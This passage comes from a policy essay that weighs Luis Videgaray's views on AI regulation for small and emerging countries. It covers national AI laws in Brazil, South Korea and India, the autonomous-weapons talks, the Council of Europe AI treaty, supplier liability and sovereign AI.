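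There is better evidence that other countries have copied the Act. ITIF lists a Peruvian law, a Turkish draft and the Brazilian bill, all of which sort AI systems by risk much as the EU does. Peru enacted its law in July 2023, a year before the EU published its final text, so the EU's draft was evidently enough to influence it.

### Four countries since 2024

Brazil's bill has advanced since Videgaray mentioned it, but it is still not law. The Senate approved it in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, put off a vote until the two houses agreed on a text, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Congress then postponed the vote until after the autumn elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports. On 1 October the bill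 was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow strict rules from Brazil's electoral court on AI in the 2026 campaign. Rules for one field thus took effect before the general law, which slightly supports Videgaray's preference for vertical rules.

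India has kept roughly to the position he described. ITIF reports that India has avoided a law like the EU's and is exploring sector-specific rules and the use of existing law. Israel chose a similar course in a December 2023 policy and does not appear to have passed a general AI law since.

South Korea changed course within months. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) calls it the world's second such law. Like the EU's, it covers all sectors, requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets extra duties for riskier systems, which it calls "high-impact" AI. The government has put guidance before penalties in the first year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised this as a model for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, but AWS is not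 a neutral judge because it would have to pay any penalties it incurred.

Even with guidance, companies have found South Korea's AI Basic Act hard to apply. By September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency duties, and firms were still unsure what counts as high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August alone (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, while another would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. Videgaray expected this difficulty with broad laws on a fast-changing technology, but the bills also show that parliament is trying to correct the law within months of its taking effect.

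The similarities do not prove that South Korea copied the EU, and South Korea's own law has reduced what European rules can add there. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Korean observers expected little further effect at home when the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, although exporters would have to respond. South Korea may also start to influence the EU. Its rules for high-impact AI already apply, while the EU's rules for high-risk AI will not start until December 2027, so a government that wants to see how such rules work in practice will learn more from South Korea than from the EU.

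## Treaties, supply chains and the position of small countries, 2024–2026

Foreign companies have a reason to obey an EU or South Korean AI law because they want customers there. Most countries have less attractive markets. In the April 2024 webinar, Videgaray said these countries face a second difficulty because companies build AI in layers that cross borders, and a single government has authority over only some of those layers.

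Videgaray's Barbados slides divide this supply chain into four layers. The first is the power, chips and data centres needed to train a model. The second is the base model, a large general-purpose model on which other firms build. The third is inference, in which further data centres run the finished model each time someone uses it. The fourth is the application, such as a tutoring program or a bank's loan software. Videgaray expected few companies to compete in base models, because the next ones would probably cost over a billion dollars each. He expected many applications, including some from governments, because they were getting cheaper and quicker to build.

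### The Costa Rican developer

His example was a developer in Costa Rica who builds an application on an American base model, using data from Europe and tools from Asia, while the computation happens abroad. He did not say what the application was for. Suppose it answers patients' questions about their medicines for a chain of clinics in San José. The American company then updates its model, and the application starts to recommend wrong doses.

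The Costa Rican authorities can order the clinics to stop using the application and fine the developer. They can't inspect the model or enter the data centre, and they may never collect a fine from an American company that has no property in Costa Rica. The developer is the only firm in the chain that the authorities can easily reach, but it did not cause the fault and cannot repair it. If the American company's terms of service exclude liability, the developer may have to compensate the patients itself.

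The gap is narrower than Videgaray suggested when he described how hard it is to regulate such a product locally. Regulating outcomes, as he prefers, avoids part of the problem. Costa Rica can hold clinics within its borders responsible for the doses they recommend, even if the computation takes place abroad.

Costa Rica cannot easily make the base model safer on its own before it arrives, but a government with authority over the company that makes the model can. Videgaray's slides include SB 1047, a failed Californian bill of 2024 that would have required safety tests before release for models that cost more than $100 million and took over 10^26 computing operations to train. Those tests could have protected patients in San José, although Costa Ricans would have had no say in them.

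### Makers and takers

Videgaray calls the few countries that build base models the makers of AI and the rest its takers. In the webinar, Brunnermeier asked whether smaller emerging economies had more to gain from global rules than the makers did. Videgaray agreed but thought the group was much larger than the question implied. "For AI purposes, most countries are small," he replied. By this measure, Indonesia is small despite its population, because developers elsewhere do not depend on Indonesian base models.

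He concluded that most of the world would clearly benefit from global regulation. A taker, which has no base-model companies for the rules to burden, would benefit from safety checks that it could not carry out itself. A maker would have to restrain its own companies and might lose ground to a rival. The countries that would have to change most therefore have weaker reasons to want global rules.

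Takers can lose from bad rules, so "clearly" is too strong. Videgaray told the same audience that AI could do the most good in poor countries, such as those in sub-Saharan Africa where patients struggle to find a specialist. A global rule that delays a useful medical model by a year would harm those patients more than patients in Boston, who already have good doctors. Whether takers gain depends on what the rule requires and how much harm it prevents.

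### The Geneva weapons talks

Videgaray thought that such rules would be very difficult to get, and his evidence was the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. (The summary of the webinar by Markus’ Academy confuses it with the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war.)

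Videgaray said that the talks on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2018 and were meant to produce something by the end of 2019. But experts had already met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* gives the dates for the formal group, which governments decided to create in 2016 and which first met in 2017. Its task was to explore the subject and agree on possible recommendations, not to negotiate a treaty. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one more in 2019. These corrections help Videgaray's argument, since governments had been talking for a decade by the time he spoke and still had not got beyond principles.

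They got little further at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Mexico and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 members, so if all 98 belong to it, about three-quarters of the membership wanted binding rules. But the conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

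Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text grew weaker over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, it referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that phrase. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The members agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 without settling whether it would be binding.

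Russia and the United States did not want the obligation, and the consensus rule allowed them to refuse it for everyone. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said afterwards that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", ABC News reports, and Videgaray had made a similar point about lawmaking in the webinar. But slowness does not explain the result well, because the diplomats produced several new drafts in two days.

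The weapons talks are also a poor guide to AI rules in general. A government that gives up an autonomous weapon may fear losing a war to one that secretly keeps it. Requiring banks to explain refused loans carries no such risk. States also do not have to stay in a forum where one member can block them. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties outside the convention, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Leaving the forum can produce binding rules, but perhaps not for the countries whose weapons worry the others most.

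### Agreements outside Geneva

Videgaray said in April 2024 that international agreements had achieved very limited success beyond principles. Three weeks later, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, and Mexico and Costa Rica took part in the negotiations. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign when it opened for signature in September 2024.

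States that join must ensure that public authorities respect human rights when they use AI, and must give people a way to challenge serious violations. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations or take other measures towards the same ends. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also largely excludes research on systems not yet in use.

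Signing the convention does not oblige a government to carry out these duties. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States signed in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, and the Trump administration has since opposed new international bodies for AI.

The convention is formally a counterexample to Videgaray's claim because it sets out legal duties, but its substance supports him, since the drafters left out the hardest military questions and let governments decide how to treat companies. It would do little for the Costa Rican developer unless the United States ratified it and chose to impose strict duties on makers of base models. Videgaray appears to have said nothing about the convention, and his Barbados slides, from two months after the first signatures, do not mention it.

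A narrower agreement between the two leading makers might achieve more. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts between the two governments in September and November 2026 led to talk of wider guardrails but no published binding text. Two governments can agree more easily than 128, and rules on American and Chinese base models would cover much of what takers use. But without a published text, other countries can't tell what the two have promised or whether they are keeping to it. The takers would also rely on an agreement they had no part in writing.

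### Guarantees and liability

Videgaray did not expect global rules soon, so he suggested that countries look at the terms on which they buy AI. An audience member at the webinar asked whether a country like Lesotho needed AI regulation at all. Videgaray replied that if companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic supply models to developers there, the country should ask what guarantees they give and who is liable when something goes wrong. He probably would not advise small Caribbean islands to write their own AI laws, though he thought every country needed a policy.

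The Central Bank of Barbados lists nine recommendations from Videgaray's lecture there, none of which is an AI law. He wanted the government to keep its options open because experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. But he thought governments needed to act on cybersecurity without delay, and he advised Barbados to consider income transfers for workers who lose their jobs. He also wanted ministers to learn about AI themselves and not leave it to their technical staff.

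Videgaray did not say what the guarantees should contain. For the clinics in San José, a useful contract could require the American company to give notice before it changes the model, keep the old version running during tests, and pay for harm its changes cause. A government can put such terms in its contracts without passing a law, and in a small country it may be the biggest customer. But a contract mainly protects the buyer. A student who signs up for a chatbot accepts whatever terms the company offers, so the state would still need consumer law that overrides unfair terms. A small country can more safely go without an AI law if its ordinary law on faulty products and services also covers software.

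An obvious weakness of this advice is that a small buyer has little bargaining power. MIT Sloan's *A good AI program must start with good data*, a web page about Videgaray, carries an undated quotation, apparently his, that "we should move away" from AI suppliers who will not adapt their terms. The threat works only if the buyer has an alternative and the supplier wants to keep its business. If meeting one country's special requirements would cost a company $20 million, for example, and it expected to earn only $5 million there, it would leave.

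If 30 countries of that size make the same demand together, the company stands to lose $150 million by refusing and only $20 million by complying, so it will probably comply. This is the case for acting as a region. The Caribbean Community, with fewer than 20 million people, most of them in Haiti, is too small to apply this pressure alone, but it could join a wider group. There is some political interest in forming such a group. Spain's digital minister told an audience in Mexico City in September 2026 that more and more countries were demanding global governance of AI (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López*, 2026). He wanted Latin America and Europe to work on it together. A small state could also ask for whatever protection a supplier already gives its European customers, which would cost the supplier much less than a new requirement.

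### Data centres at home

Many emerging economies prefer a different approach, usually called sovereign AI. They want to keep data within their borders, own the computers that process it, and sometimes train their own models. In the webinar, Videgaray doubted that this was efficient, because large models have economies of scale. A country that spends its budget on a small base model may get a worse model than it could rent.

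Conditions in the Caribbean support Videgaray's position on training large models. The Portulans Institute's *The Caribbean of the Future* reports that the region lacks the reliable internet access, computing power and good data that developers of these models need. The same shortages also limit countries that only use AI. The institute cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI could raise productivity in 8% to 12% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, but that poor infrastructure will keep up to half of those jobs from benefiting fully. Some spending on networks and computing therefore makes sense even for a country that never trains a model.

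CAF, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, goes further. "We cannot rely solely on imported systems," its representative told a university conference, according to Caymanian Times' *CAF presents roadmap for national AI implementation at UWI Five Islands conference*. The speaker called for data centres and policies designed for local conditions, and for coordination between island states. CAF has an interest in this, as it has invested $2.8 billion in the region's digital infrastructure and public services over six years, but its point about dependence is still a good one. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and its government can order it to stop serving a country. Videgaray's argument about efficiency does not answer this, because local systems can be worth their extra cost as insurance against these risks.

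He had a better reply to worries about culture. He accepted that companies train most base models mainly on English text, with little influence from local languages and norms. But developers can adjust a model's answers in the application layer, for example by having it draw on a chosen set of local documents. The country still depends on whoever supplies the model. Models that anyone can download and run reduce that dependence, because a supplier cannot take back a copy already on a server in Bridgetown. Since the webinar, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released strong downloadable models, which makes it cheaper for a small country to keep a fallback.

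### His business interests

Videgaray also works in the industry he advises on. He became a partner at Affinity Partners in 2023 and leads its AI practice, according to the World Economic Forum's *Luis Videgaray Caso*. Affinity is the private equity firm of Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law. Videgaray also co-founded Brain Co., which sells AI to governments and large firms, and sits on its board. Calcalist's *Jared Kushner and Elad Gil launch Brain Co., raising $30M Series A* reports that the company has a partnership with OpenAI, and that Affinity was one of its two lead investors when it launched publicly in September 2025. Brain Co. began with a February 2024 meeting between Kushner, the investor Elad Gil and Videgaray, according to Ynet's *Jared Kushner launches AI startup with top Israeli tech entrepreneur*.

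The webinar took place two months after that meeting. Brunnermeier introduced Videgaray as a former minister and MIT expert, and neither of them mentioned Affinity or the new venture. Some of his advice suits a company of this kind. In Barbados he said that governments should revise purchasing rules that require suppliers to have a ten-year record, which no AI start-up can show. That is sensible advice for any government that wants recent technology, but he had a commercial interest in giving it. His call for guarantees and liability conflicts with that interest, because it would put costs on OpenAI, his company's partner.

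The Barbados lecture of November 2024 appears to be his last full public statement on AI policy. It came three months after a long podcast interview, *Luis Videgaray* (2024).

### Learning from different rules

Brunnermeier suggested in the webinar that countries might do well to try different rules and then adopt whatever works best. Videgaray evidently replied "I 100% agree", although the transcript prints this under the host's name. He added that the variety should humble everyone, since it showed that nobody knew how to regulate AI. He hoped governments would change course once they saw the results, instead of "doubling down".

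India has changed its AI policy quickly. Videgaray notes in his slides that the government told parliament in April 2023 that it planned no AI law, but in March 2024 required platforms to get permission before offering "unreliable" models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement later that month, after start-ups complained. The rule lasted only two weeks, so other governments can learn almost nothing from it about the effects of requiring permission.

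A useful experiment needs more time and some agreement on what to measure. If one country counts complaints about AI lending and another compares approval rates between ethnic groups, nobody can tell whose borrowers are better off. Researchers can do part of this work. For example, *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) draws lessons for the region from Peru and Chile. Videgaray's advice to Barbados to exchange information with other governments serves the same purpose.

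On this view, countries would converge by copying one another's rules after seeing the results, and a treaty could follow once their rules were similar. That is reasonable for lending or medical advice, where a bad rule mostly harms people in the country that chose it and its parliament can repeal it. It is much less reasonable for dangers that cross borders. If one country's lax rules allow a company to release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals everywhere, other countries are harmed by rules they did not choose.

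Differences in national rules also weaken the small states that Videgaray wants to help. If the 30 countries in the earlier example each make different demands, the company could have to spend $600 million to protect $150 million of earnings, and it can again afford to leave. The countries would do better to vary the rules for their own banks and clinics while asking foreign suppliers for the same guarantees.
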